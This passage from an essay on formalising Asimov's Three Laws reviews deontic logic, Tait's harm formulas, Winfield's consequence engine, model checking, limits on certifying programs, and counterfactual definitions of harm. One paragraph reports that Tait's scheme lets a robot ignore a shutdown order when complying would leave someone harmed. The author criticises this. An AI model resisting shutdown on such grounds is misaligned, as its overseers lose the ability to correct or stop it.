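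That omission can produce a contradiction. Suppose that two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. Let p mean that the first is injured and q that the second is, and suppose the robot can prove that one or the other will happen. Even in the standard logic, four steps are enough:

1. "p or q" is provable, so it ought to be the case. This is the same as ○(¬p → q).
2. The First Law gives ○¬p and ○¬q.
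3. Steps 1 and 2 together give ○q.
4. But ○q and ○¬q cannot both be true.

In ordinary logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction. This is dangerous under Bringsjord and colleagues' plan, which allows a robot to perform only actions that it can prove permissible. If the robot's rules contradicted each other, it could prove every action permissible.

Formal rules can also produce contradictory obligations after someone has failed in a duty. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate this with a paradox from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A surgeon, Jones, ought to operate, and it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient that he will. If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. In fact he does not operate. This situation is ordinary, but in standard deontic logic the first two statements imply that he ought to tell the patient and the last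 two imply that he ought not. A robot needs rules for such situations because it will sometimes injure someone by mistake and must then call for help. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged the problem and were trying to adapt logics that can handle it.

Their fallback for cases the program could not decide was for the robot to suspend its behaviour and consult its human overseers. This may be sensible in a hospital corridor, but if the robot near the stairwell suspends its behaviour, it lets the person walk on.

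Defeasible deontic logic avoids some of these contradictions by letting one rule defeat another. Take two rules and a ranking:

- Rule 1: if an action would injure someone, the robot is obliged not to do it.
- Rule 2: if someone has ordered an action, the robot is obliged to do it.
- Rule 1 defeats rule 2.

If someone orders a robot to injure a person, only the obligation not to injure remains, so the First Law takes priority over the Second. The logic also has an operator for duties that take effect only after another duty is breached, as in "do not enter the room, but if you are in it, leave".

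Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues gave rules of this kind to a simulated robot arm in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026). The arm had to push a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell was forbidden unless a sign turned green, and if the cube entered it while it was forbidden, the arm had to push the cube out. Before each push, a learned model predicted from the camera image where the cube would end up, and the program discarded pushes that were predicted to break the rules.

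Over 400 runs, the arm kept the cube out of forbidden cells 64.7% of the time, nearly six times as often as an arm with no laws. When the researchers gave the program the cube's true position, the figure rose to 93%. Most of the failures therefore came from perception and prediction. The logic took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision. Errors also triggered the repair rule, which ordered the cube out of the centre 129 times, including 68 when the cube was not there. A 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%.

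Waldner and colleagues then scored the same episodes under different readings of the rule. "Keep out of the centre cell" could apply to the middle of the cube or to the whole cube, and to its entire path or only to the places where it came to rest. Compliance ranged from 65.5% to 97.8% depending on the reading. The experiment involved one cube, no people and a rule about a clearly marked square, whereas "injure" and "come to harm" have far more possible readings.

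When rules in this experiment both called for and prohibited entering the centre, a further rule required the arm to stop moving. The First Law's inaction clause would not always allow the arm to stop.

A program can also rank actions by the laws without using a logic of duties. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), a supervising program takes two or three possible tasks, gets a simulator's estimate of each task's outcome, and ranks the tasks by Asimov's laws. Such a program relies on the simulator to determine what counts as harm.

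### Tait's formulas for the Three Laws

Tait (2025) goes further than the logicians and writes out all three laws as mathematics in *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He blames the laws' failures on vague language and calls fixing them "a simple matter". He also says Weld and Etzioni's planner covers the duty to intervene, although they left that duty open.

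His measure of harm is expected discounted damage. For an action a and a person h, it is

d(a, h) = E[ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) r(t) dt ].

r(t) is the rate at which the person suffers physical or psychological damage at time t, and T is how far ahead the robot looks. The factor e^(−λt) gives later damage less weight, and E averages over the possible futures, weighted by the probability the robot assigns to each. The harm threshold X is the amount of damage at which an action starts to count as harmful. Tait leaves legal and regulatory authorities to set X, T and λ.

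The formula settles several questions that Asimov left open. Because it averages, a 1% chance of an injury of size 100 counts the same as a certain injury of size 1. It does not count damage that the robot has no reason to expect, so a badly informed robot can comply more easily.

Because of the discount, even a severe injury that is certain to happen doesn't count as harm if it is far enough in the future. A sudden injury of size L that is certain to happen at time t contributes L × e^(−λt), which falls to the threshold X when t = ln(L/X)/λ. If λ is set so that the weight halves every hour, an injury ten times the threshold stops counting as harm when it is more than about 3.3 hours away. For an injury a hundred times the threshold, the limit is about 6.6 hours. The robot that leaves oil on the highway would comply if the crash came the next morning. Authorities could choose a much smaller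 λ, but then the robot would have to predict much further ahead.

Tait sorts the robot's possible actions into three sets:

- The consent set, F_C, contains every action to which at least one person has validly consented.
- The set F_U contains every action that keeps damage below X for each person who has not consented to it.
- The "paradox set", F_P, contains every action that causes damage of X or more to every person.

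The priority ordering then has four steps:

1. If someone has requested an action that is in F_C or F_U and within the robot's declared domain of work, the robot carries out the highest-ranked request.
2. Otherwise, if F_C contains an action within that domain, the robot chooses the one that will keep it working longest.
3. Otherwise, if F_U contains one, the robot chooses the action with the least total damage, and breaks ties by its own working life.
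4. Otherwise, it chooses from F_P the action whose worst damage to any one person is smallest, and breaks ties by total damage.

The threshold in the four-step version answers Bostrom's objection by letting orders affect what the robot does. Any requested action in F_U is acceptable, even if another would be slightly safer. Tait's separate formula for the First Law lacks this advantage because it selects the least damaging action in F_U regardless of orders.

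#### Two people and three actions

Suppose a bystander is standing close to the person who is walking towards the stairwell. The robot has an order to deliver its tray, the threshold X is 10, and nobody has consented to anything. Blocking someone's path is within the robot's declared domain. The damage figures are invented:

| Action | d for the walker | d for the bystander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
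| Continue the delivery | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Stop | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Block the walker's path | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Continuing and stopping both leave the walker above the threshold, so only blocking is in F_U. The delivery order does not qualify at step 1, F_C is empty, and at step 3 the robot blocks the walker's path. The First Law should require this result, and the formulas produce it without treating inaction as a special case.

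Now suppose that the bystander has ordered the tray and consents to the robot passing close to him. His consent puts "continue" in F_C, even though the walker has consented to nothing. The delivery order now qualifies at step 1, so the robot delivers the tray and the walker falls. Tait does not seem to have intended this, since the revised First Law protects "each identifiable human". Removing F_C from the policy would be enough to correct the mistake, because F_U already treats consent person by person.

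Suppose instead that nobody has consented, but blocking would knock the bystander over, so that his damage is 15 and the total is 18. Every action now takes one person above the threshold and leaves the other below it. F_U is empty because someone is always harmed, and F_P is empty because it contains only actions that harm everyone. All three sets are empty, so the policy selects no action.

Tait's own example has a worse result. Two cars are sinking and the robot can save the people in only one. Saving either car leaves its occupants below the threshold, so neither rescue is in F_P. Doing nothing harms everyone, so it is the only action in F_P. Under step 4, the robot must therefore let both cars sink, the opposite of what Tait wants.

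This can also be repaired by having the robot apply the comparison in step 4 to all its actions, instead of only those in F_P, when F_U is empty. In the stairwell case it would then block the walker's path, because doing so reduces the worst damage from 40 to 15. With the cars, the worst damage to any one person is the same whatever the robot does, so it would choose a rescue based on the tie-break on total damage.

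The definitions also leave the robot with no permitted action if it can identify no people. All three sets contain only actions for which at least one person has damage of zero or more. Damage is never negative, so this condition excludes nothing when someone is present. If the robot can identify nobody, no action meets the condition and the sets are empty.

#### Which request comes first?

The Second Law needs a rule for competing orders. Tait gives each request a key made of three numbers and selects the request with the smallest key, comparing the first numbers and moving on only if they are equal:

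( −authority, time of the request, cost of the action )

Choosing the smallest key favours the person with the most authority, because each key begins with a minus sign before that person's authority. If a supervisor has authority 3 and a visitor has authority 1, their keys begin with −3 and −1. The supervisor wins because −3 is smaller.

The formula puts the other two numbers in a different order from Tait's prose. His revised Second Law ranks requests by authority, then efficiency, then the order in which people made them, but the formula puts time before cost. Suppose two nurses have equal authority. One asks at 10:00 for a slow, high-cost task, and the other asks at 10:01 for a quick one. The robot would serve the second nurse first under the prose version, but the first nurse under the formula. Two requests rarely arrive at exactly the same moment, so cost would almost never matter under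 the formula. Swapping time and cost would make the formula match the prose.

#### What the repairs do not reach

These errors are in the wording and take only a few lines to correct, which supports Tait's view up to a point. Other errors follow from his choices. He accepts that a robot may resist being shut down if resisting would better satisfy the First or Second Law, and he regards this permissiveness as deliberate. His formulas treat an order to shut down like any other request, so the robot ignores it if shutting down would leave someone above the threshold. The machines in "The Evitable Conflict" could justify staying in charge in the same way.

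The damage rate r is a harder problem. Tait gives it no unit or method of measurement, so someone still has to put a broken arm and a bad fright on the same scale. He expects legal rules about liability to supply the threshold, but those rules are not written as numbers on such a scale.

He also defines r as the damage that an action "induces" in a person, and "induces" can be read in two ways. If it covers only damage that the robot causes, a robot that stands still induces no damage when the walker falls. Stopping would then be in F_U, and the robot would have no duty to rescue. If it covers all the damage that a person suffers after the robot acts, the duty to rescue remains, but r also includes harm that the robot cannot affect. If one identifiable person had a serious illness, r would be above the threshold for that person whatever the robot did. F_U would then be empty, and the robot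 could obey no orders unless somebody had consented to something.

A designer could avoid both results by counting only the damage that a different choice by the robot would have prevented. That requires a causal comparison between what happened and what would otherwise have happened, but Tait's formulas don't define a baseline for this comparison.

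## Can a robot foresee harm, and can anyone prove that it keeps the laws?

Tait's formulas need a figure for the damage each action would lead to, which a robot can get only by predicting what will happen. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu built a robot that makes such predictions. Its "consequence engine" simulates each possible next action before the robot moves.

### The consequence engine

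The engine works in a loop:

1. It takes the current position and heading of the robot and of everyone nearby.
2. For each possible action, it simulates what the robot and the other people would do over the next few seconds.
3. It scores the outcome separately for the robot and for each person. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a likely fall into a hole.
4. It compares the scores and passes the acceptable actions to the robot's ordinary controller.

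In the paper's example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four options:

| Action | Score for the robot | Score for the person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

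If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot may take any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it must take the action with the lowest score for the person. Here it must go right and collide with her. Winfield and colleagues thought this rule matched both halves of the First Law remarkably well, although they did not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. Winfield (2014) added in the blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* that the rule also appears to implement the Third Law. The rule has no counterpart to the Second Law, because nobody gives the robot orders.

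The rule does not quite capture the Third Law. Suppose two actions would save the person equally well, but one drops the robot into the hole. Both have the lowest score for the person, so the rule permits both.

The researchers tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One ran the engine and another stood in for the person. The hole was an imaginary 60 cm square in a 220 by 180 cm arena. The "person" could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but it steered away from obstacles, so the first robot could save it by blocking its path. A camera system tracked both robots. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real time, so in each half-second cycle it could simulate 300 seconds, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of 30 actions.

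When one "person" was at risk, the robot saved it in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs. The researchers then added a second "person" at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

In the 14 failures there was time to save one of the two "persons", according to Winfield, but the videos showed the robot starting towards one, turning towards the other almost at once, and reaching neither in time. The engine starts afresh every half-second, with no memory of its last choice. This corrects the simulator's errors as the robot gets closer, but it also lets the robot abandon a rescue it has begun. Similarly, the robot in "Runaround" circles the selenium pool because two pulls on it are in balance. In the successful runs, small differences in starting time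 and position upset the balance, so the engine detected danger to one "person" first.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but they thought ethicists should write it. That is a good reason not to rank one person above another, but a weaker one for leaving the tie unbroken. The robot could have tossed a coin without ranking anyone, which would probably have prevented many of the failures. It would have to stick to the result, since tossing again every half-second would make it dither at random.

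### Checking the governing program

Trials cover only the situations that the experimenters set up. Model checking covers more, because it uses one program to test whether a stated property holds in every state that another program can reach. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the consequence engine as a separate governing program so that they could check it this way.

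The e-pucks' software had added several considerations into one number for each action. For the rebuilt version, as *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, the researchers replaced this number with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome is and who suffers it. Let S(h, a) be the total severity of the predicted outcomes for actors of type h if the robot takes action a. The program then filters the actions:

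1. Keep the actions with the lowest S(human, a).
2. Among these, keep the actions with the lowest S(robot, a).
3. From what remains, take the action that brings the robot closest to its goal.

This puts the First and Third Laws in order of priority and stops the robot from sacrificing itself when another action would protect the person just as well. The choice of scores still matters, because with the scores above, two collisions (8) count as better than one fall (10), but three collisions (12) count as worse.

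A model checker needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its target, but it could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. They therefore proved the weaker result that a person does not fall if the robot registers that the person is in danger and that there is a safe path to that person.

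They also calculated that the first person never fell, but the second fell with a probability of 0.71875 (23 in 32). The robot's first move was always to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between the robot and the second person. This move did not break the ranking, because nobody was in danger yet. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a harmless move now will leave the robot unable to help later. The inaction clause arguably requires that kind of foresight.

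Dennis and colleagues then checked the governing program without any grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each one have any combination of four outcomes: the person falls, the robot falls, the person collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. In every one, if the program selected an action predicted to drop the person into the hole, all the other actions were predicted to do the same. If it selected an action predicted to drop the robot into the hole, every alternative was predicted to make the person fall, the robot fall, or the person collide with something.

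### All three laws in one robot

A governor that can only veto actions cannot fully carry out the inaction clause, because the rescue may not be among the actions it receives. Robohub describes Winfield's engine as this kind of governor. The e-puck robot could still make rescues because its list of actions covered every point on a small grid, including points in the "person's" path. In a larger space, simulating every action on such a list would take too long.

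In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues solved this by adding a planner. If every task the controller generates would leave the person too close to danger, the planner adds three points on her predicted path where the robot could intercept her. They also added the Second Law. Their governor compares tasks first by the person's distance from danger, then by how well each task carries out her order, then by the robot's distance from danger.

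Two tasks count as equally safe if both keep the person beyond a set distance (1.5 m in most of the trials) from the danger. Like the limit ε in the reply to Bostrom's objection, this threshold lets orders affect the choice between tasks.

Bremner and colleagues tested the governor on small humanoid NAO robots, one of which again played the person. When the robot's own goal was a dangerous object, it went to a safe one instead. When the person ordered it to go to the dangerous object, it obeyed. When the person walked towards the danger, the robot intercepted them first, even if this meant postponing an order. The researchers describe one representative trial for each condition, so the results show that the ranking can work but not how often it fails.

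The "person" also moved at only about 0.02 m/s. The person near the open stairwell is walking 60 times as fast, and a governor that decides about once a second would have two or three chances to act before she reached the edge.

For the model checking, Bremner and colleagues wrote one property for each law. Whenever the governor selects a task:

- First Law: no other task would keep the person safer, unless both already keep her beyond the set distance.
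- Second Law: if another task would carry out the order better, it would put the person in more danger.
- Third Law: if another task would be safer for the robot, it would either put the person in more danger or carry out the order less well.

These meanings come from their prose. Their printed formula for the First Law swaps the two tasks, so it needs correcting before reuse.

With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three, the researchers gave up after a week. They then assumed that if one task beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. This reduced the model to 1,708,076 states, and the proofs took between 64 and 76 hours each. The assumption also rules out circular comparisons, in which no task is best and the governor selects nothing.

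Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three tasks is enough because the planner adds three. In the rescue trials, though, the governor compared five tasks, two for objects and three for interception points. A consistent ranking should work for five tasks as it does for three, but the model checking did not verify this.

### What the proofs leave to the simulator and the designer

During these checks, the model checker supplied the governor with possible predictions without testing whether they were true. The proofs therefore hold even if the simulator is inaccurate, so someone may still come to harm even when the governor keeps the laws according to its predictions.

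Bremner and colleagues' simulator assumes that a person walks in a straight line towards some object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops if the robot comes within half a metre. These assumptions suited a robot programmed to behave that way, but the person near the stairwell may have seen the drop. Let q be the probability that she has seen it and will stop by herself. If a fall scores 10 and a collision scores 4, standing still has an expected score of 10(1 − q) and blocking her path has a score of 4, so blocking is better only if q is below 0.6. A simulator that assumes she is unaware sets q to 0, so the robot would bump into her even if she were about to stop, and the proof that it keeps the First Law would still be valid.

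The designer's rules can also be wrong. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* points out that the proofs about Asimov's laws did not test whether the ranking matched the values of the people affected. Its example shows how easily a mismatch can go unnoticed. The designers of a smart-home program adopt the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They give the lights a value of −1 because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. When a fire breaks out at night, people need light to leave, so the bad consequence (using electricity) is a means to the good one (their escape). The program therefore rules out the evacuation.

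A model checker could have confirmed that this program applied its principle correctly, but to find the mistake, the designers needed a property that describes a situation and the right response to it, such as "if there is a fire, the house always evacuates". Such checks can reveal a bad rule only in situations that somebody thought to describe.

### Keeping a proof valid while a robot learns

A proof applies to the program that the model checker examined, and may no longer hold if the robot later learns a new behaviour. Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) addresses this problem in response to Weld and Etzioni. She calls an agent Asimovian if, after it adapts, it can verify reasonably quickly that it still has the properties its users specified. She considered the First Law too general to check directly, and replaced it with specific properties such as "never delete a user's file".

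Gordon represents an agent's plan as a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states with arrows showing which actions lead from one to another. The designers verify the plan before they release the agent, and the agent verifies it again each time it changes the plan. If the changed plan fails to satisfy a required property, the agent repairs it or tries a different change.

Her example has a lander on another planet and two rovers. One rover collects samples and hands them to the other, which delivers them to the lander. She checks two properties of their combined plan, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually":

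- □¬(rover delivers ∧ lander transmits). The second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth.
- □(first rover delivers → ◇ lander receives). If the first rover hands over samples, the lander eventually receives something.

If the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, it does not need to verify the plan again. A property holds for a plan if it holds for every sequence of actions that the plan allows. Deleting an action only removes sequences, so any property that held for the original plan still holds. This does not guarantee that the plan is still useful, because a plan that allows no actions would also satisfy the property.

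Changes that allow new sequences may require another check. A full check can be slow because the combined plan grows exponentially with the number of agents. Gordon therefore wrote algorithms that recheck only the affected part of the plan, and in her tests one of them was up to half a billion times faster than a full check.

The "never" property resembles the First Law's ban on injury, and the "eventually" property resembles its duty to rescue. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot could satisfy "if a person is walking towards the stairwell, eventually block her path" by arriving after she had fallen. A useful rescue rule would need a time limit, such as 2.5 seconds.

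### Why no rulebook can certify every safe program

Gordon's method works because her plans have a finite number of states. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks what happens without that restriction. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper enforces one of three rules:

- Safety: the program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
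- Confidentiality: the program's published output is the same whichever of two secrets it receives.
- Response: the program eventually gives a valid answer to every input.

For each rule, the gatekeeper has one rulebook for approving programs and another for rejecting them. The theorem is that no such pair can correctly sort every program, for any of the three rules. It depends on three assumptions:

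1. The programs can carry out any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory.
2. The rules concern what a program visibly does, not how its code is written.
3. Every verdict comes with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For the safety rule, the argument runs as follows:

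1. Take any program M. Write a new program p that runs M internally and performs the forbidden operation only if M stops.
2. Program p is safe exactly when M never stops.
3. Suppose that a rulebook had a certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one. If M never stops, a search through the possible certificates would eventually find one for p, which would prove that M never stops.
4. If M does stop, simply running it will reveal this. By running M and searching for certificates at the same time, one could always find out whether M stops.
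5. Turing showed that this is impossible, so there is no such rulebook.

One of Pérez-Acle's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program tests the even numbers in turn and performs the forbidden operation if it finds a counterexample. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

The three rules fail in different ways:

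| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

If a program performs the forbidden operation, a record of the run proves it. But no finite record can prove that a program will never return an answer, since it may just be slow. A record of past answers also can't show that the program will return an answer for every future input.

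Any rulebook that approves only safe programs also fails to approve at least one safe program. That program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook approved the program, the program would find its certificate and become unsafe, so the approval would be wrong. A rulebook that makes no mistakes therefore never approves it, and the program searches for ever without doing harm. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking program, and adding a rule to cover it would create a new rulebook that misses another safe program.

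### What a checker can still do

Real computers have limited memory and robots run for limited periods, so the first assumption is not literally true of them. If a program may run for only T steps, a checker can run it for T steps and observe the result. However, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is never wrong must take roughly T steps on some programs, because a program could run a faster checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts before time runs out. A machine with m bits of memory can have 2ᵐ states, so an exhaustive check may be possible in theory but far too slow in practice. Bremner and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they went from two tasks to three.

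Such awkward programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. He does not claim that these rates apply to real AI agents, whose programs are not random.

A gatekeeper can also avoid the theorem by accepting that it will turn away some safe programs. Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the set that it must approve. It needs only a checkable set A such that

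O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A then contains every program the gatekeeper must approve and no unsafe ones. For example, the gatekeeper could approve only programs that load a number and return it. These are easy to recognise and obviously safe, although they do very little. A verifier for Linux kernel extensions applies the same principle to more useful programs, approving those it can prove safe and rejecting the rest. Alternatively, each program can come with its own proof, which the gatekeeper checks. Proofs that a particular mobile robot brakes in time also avoid the theorem, because they cover one controller and not every possible program.

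A third method is to let a program run and block the forbidden operation if it is about to happen. This suits a robot whose main software is too large or changeable to verify, because engineers need to check only the monitor, the small program that does the blocking. But "injure a person" is not an instruction in a robot's code that the monitor can intercept. The same arm movement may be harmless in an empty room and dangerous in a crowded one, so the monitor still has to predict whether a movement will injure someone. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that his forbidden operation is a specified event and not a model of harm.

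He also concludes that the inaction clause is the hardest part of Asimov's laws to certify, because it resembles the response rule. The comparison holds only if the duty to rescue has no deadline and covers an unlimited range of situations. A short record is enough to establish whether a robot blocked the person's path within 2.5 seconds. For a finite list of situations, a checker could run the robot's program in each one and see whether it acts in time. The designer would still have to choose the situations, and the checker would rely on a simulator to predict what the person does in each.

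## What counts as harm, and compared with what?

Every method so far has relied on a designer to decide which outcomes are harmful. Even Tait's harm threshold only sets how much damage is too much, without giving a baseline to measure it from.

The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. In this table, 1 means that a person is physically well and 0 that she is dead, and the figures are invented:

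| What the robot does | Before | Afterwards | If it had done nothing | Worse than before? | Worse than under inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls a drowning swimmer out and breaks her arm | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Watches her drown | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Spills a patient's medicine, so that she stays ill | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No | Yes |

As with Robbie and the tractor, the rescue counts as harm if the outcome is compared with the past, while the robot that watched the swimmer drown did no harm compared with inaction. Spilling the medicine counts as harm only in the comparison with inaction.

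Comparing with the past also holds a robot responsible for changes it didn't cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* illustrates this with a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that loses points for any irreversible change since the start takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

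### Comparing with a default action

According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The paper turns this into a formula using a structural causal model, a set of equations that determines each event from its causes and from background factors such as a patient's genes. To work out what would have happened under a different action, one keeps the background factors the same, changes the action and solves the equations again.

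Suppose that an agent took action a and the outcome was y. The harm, compared with a default action ā, is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}.

Here y\* is a possible outcome of the default action, P is its probability given what actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The sum covers every possible y\*. Because of the "max", cases in which the person gained do not offset cases in which she lost.

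Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Let U be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. For every 100 patients:

| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment | Expected harm |
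|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 0.1 |

Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, but 10 of them would have died of the disease anyway. A program that compared only survival rates could not choose between the treatments. Richens and colleagues propose that the program subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility, where λ is how strongly it should avoid causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

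The harm is 0.1 only if the allergy is equally common among patients who would and would not recover untreated. If it affected only those who would have died anyway, the harm would be 0, and if only those who would have recovered, 0.2. A clinical trial could not tell these three cases apart, because survival would be 80% in each and no patient can both take the drug and go without it. A robot that uses this definition therefore needs a causal model that outcome data cannot fully confirm.

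Richens and colleagues also prove that a designer cannot avoid the problem by scoring actions and outcomes alone. Under mild conditions, for any such scoring system there is some change in circumstances after which the highest-scoring policy does needless harm, even if the agent retrains. The theorem does not show how common such changes are. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, though, measuring harm directly helped a great deal. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

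### Comparing with a default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d instead of a default action. It represents how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. An action harms her if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for her than d.
2. Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

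The action "strictly" harms her if, in addition, the alternative would not really have left her even worse off. Causation here allows a comparison that changes the action while holding some other facts as they actually were.

In the medical example, let d be the utility of surviving. If the only choice is between treating and not treating, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10 patients in 100, as Richens and colleagues also find. If the doctor can choose either treatment, each harms 16 patients in 100, because 16 of the 20 who die after one treatment would have lived with the other. Richens and colleagues object that people normally call a drug less effective, not harmful, when its only fault is that another would have worked better.

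The definitions also differ over rescues that injure the person rescued. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over, so the self-driving car steers into a safety fence, injuring him. Suppose Bob's condition scores 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. If the default action is not to intervene, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of max{0, 0 − 0.5} = 0.

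Under the other definition, steering into the fence does harm Bob, because he would be unhurt if we removed the fence and held fixed that he did not hit the other car. It does not strictly harm him, because without the fence he would have hit the other car. Bob replies that his car should have alerted him and that he would then have steered clear. If that was a real option, his car strictly harmed him. The verdict therefore depends on which options the model includes, and a manufacturer could make its car look less harmful by leaving some out.

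### Harm that would have happened anyway

Holding facts fixed matters most when a second cause would have had the same effect without the first. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so on a simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Given that fact, he would have lived without the heart attack, so on their account the heart attack harmed him.

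Beckers and colleagues give the example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The bombing leaves nobody worse off than if the drone had done nothing, but Beckers and colleagues still count it as harm.

Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by measuring only some of an action's effects. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have done so, the total harm is zero, but the direct harm, which ignores Alice's effect on Eve, is Bob's whole loss. They think both measures are necessary because people judge some cases differently even when the same equations describe them. A thief who takes $1 and so prevents a worse thief from taking $2 seems to harm the victim, while someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture arguably does not harm him.

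Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose which effects to count without a principle for choosing. Their own fixed rule has a different fault, which Richens and colleagues illustrate with a drowning soldier. If his officer swims out to save him, one sharpshooter will shoot the soldier, and if the officer stays on the bank, another will. The officer stays, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The rule holds fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. It therefore counts the officer as having harmed the soldier, although nobody could have saved him. Swimming out would not count as harm, because without a rescuer the soldier drowns whatever the sharpshooters do. A robot whose First Law used this definition would have to attempt the rescue even though it would fail.

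### Failing to rescue someone

Both definitions use the default to distinguish harming a person from merely failing to benefit her. Batman does not harm Robin by keeping golf clubs he might have given him, because Robin had no reason to expect them. A customer who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects a tip.

The same applies to rescue. Suppose a patient with the disease above goes untreated and dies. For a passing bystander, Richens and colleagues set the default at no treatment, so the harm is zero. For a doctor with a duty to give treatment 1, the default is treatment 1, which would have saved such a patient with probability 0.6, so the harm is 0.6. Neither definition can establish whether someone has a duty to rescue, so the designer has to build any such duty into the default.

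Asimov's inaction clause requires a robot to prevent harm, and a default utility expresses this duty better than a default action. If rescue is the default action, a clumsy rescue that injures someone counts as harmless because it is compared with itself. If the default utility is that of being unhurt, the injury counts as harm, but the robot still has no duty to give people gifts such as golf clubs.

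Applied to the open stairwell, with the robot's three options, this default gives the following results if blocking the person's path would bruise her:

- Continuing the delivery strictly harms her, because she falls and blocking her path would have prevented it.
- Stopping strictly harms her for the same reason.
- Blocking her path harms her but does not strictly harm her, because either alternative would have been worse.

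A First Law that banned all harm would rule out every option. A ban on strict harm leaves only the rescue.

Richens and colleagues think that using a default utility to define harm holds people responsible for too much. In one of their examples, Alice does not give Bob a golf club, and Eve robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had had the club. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, Alice harmed Bob. This seems unfair to Alice, but a robot must meet roughly that standard under the inaction clause.

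### Doing nothing as the baseline

Researchers on AI side effects usually want to discourage damage that nobody thought to list. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the agent, at each step,

reward for the task − β × (distance between the actual state and the baseline state),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the baseline state is the one the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. This solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

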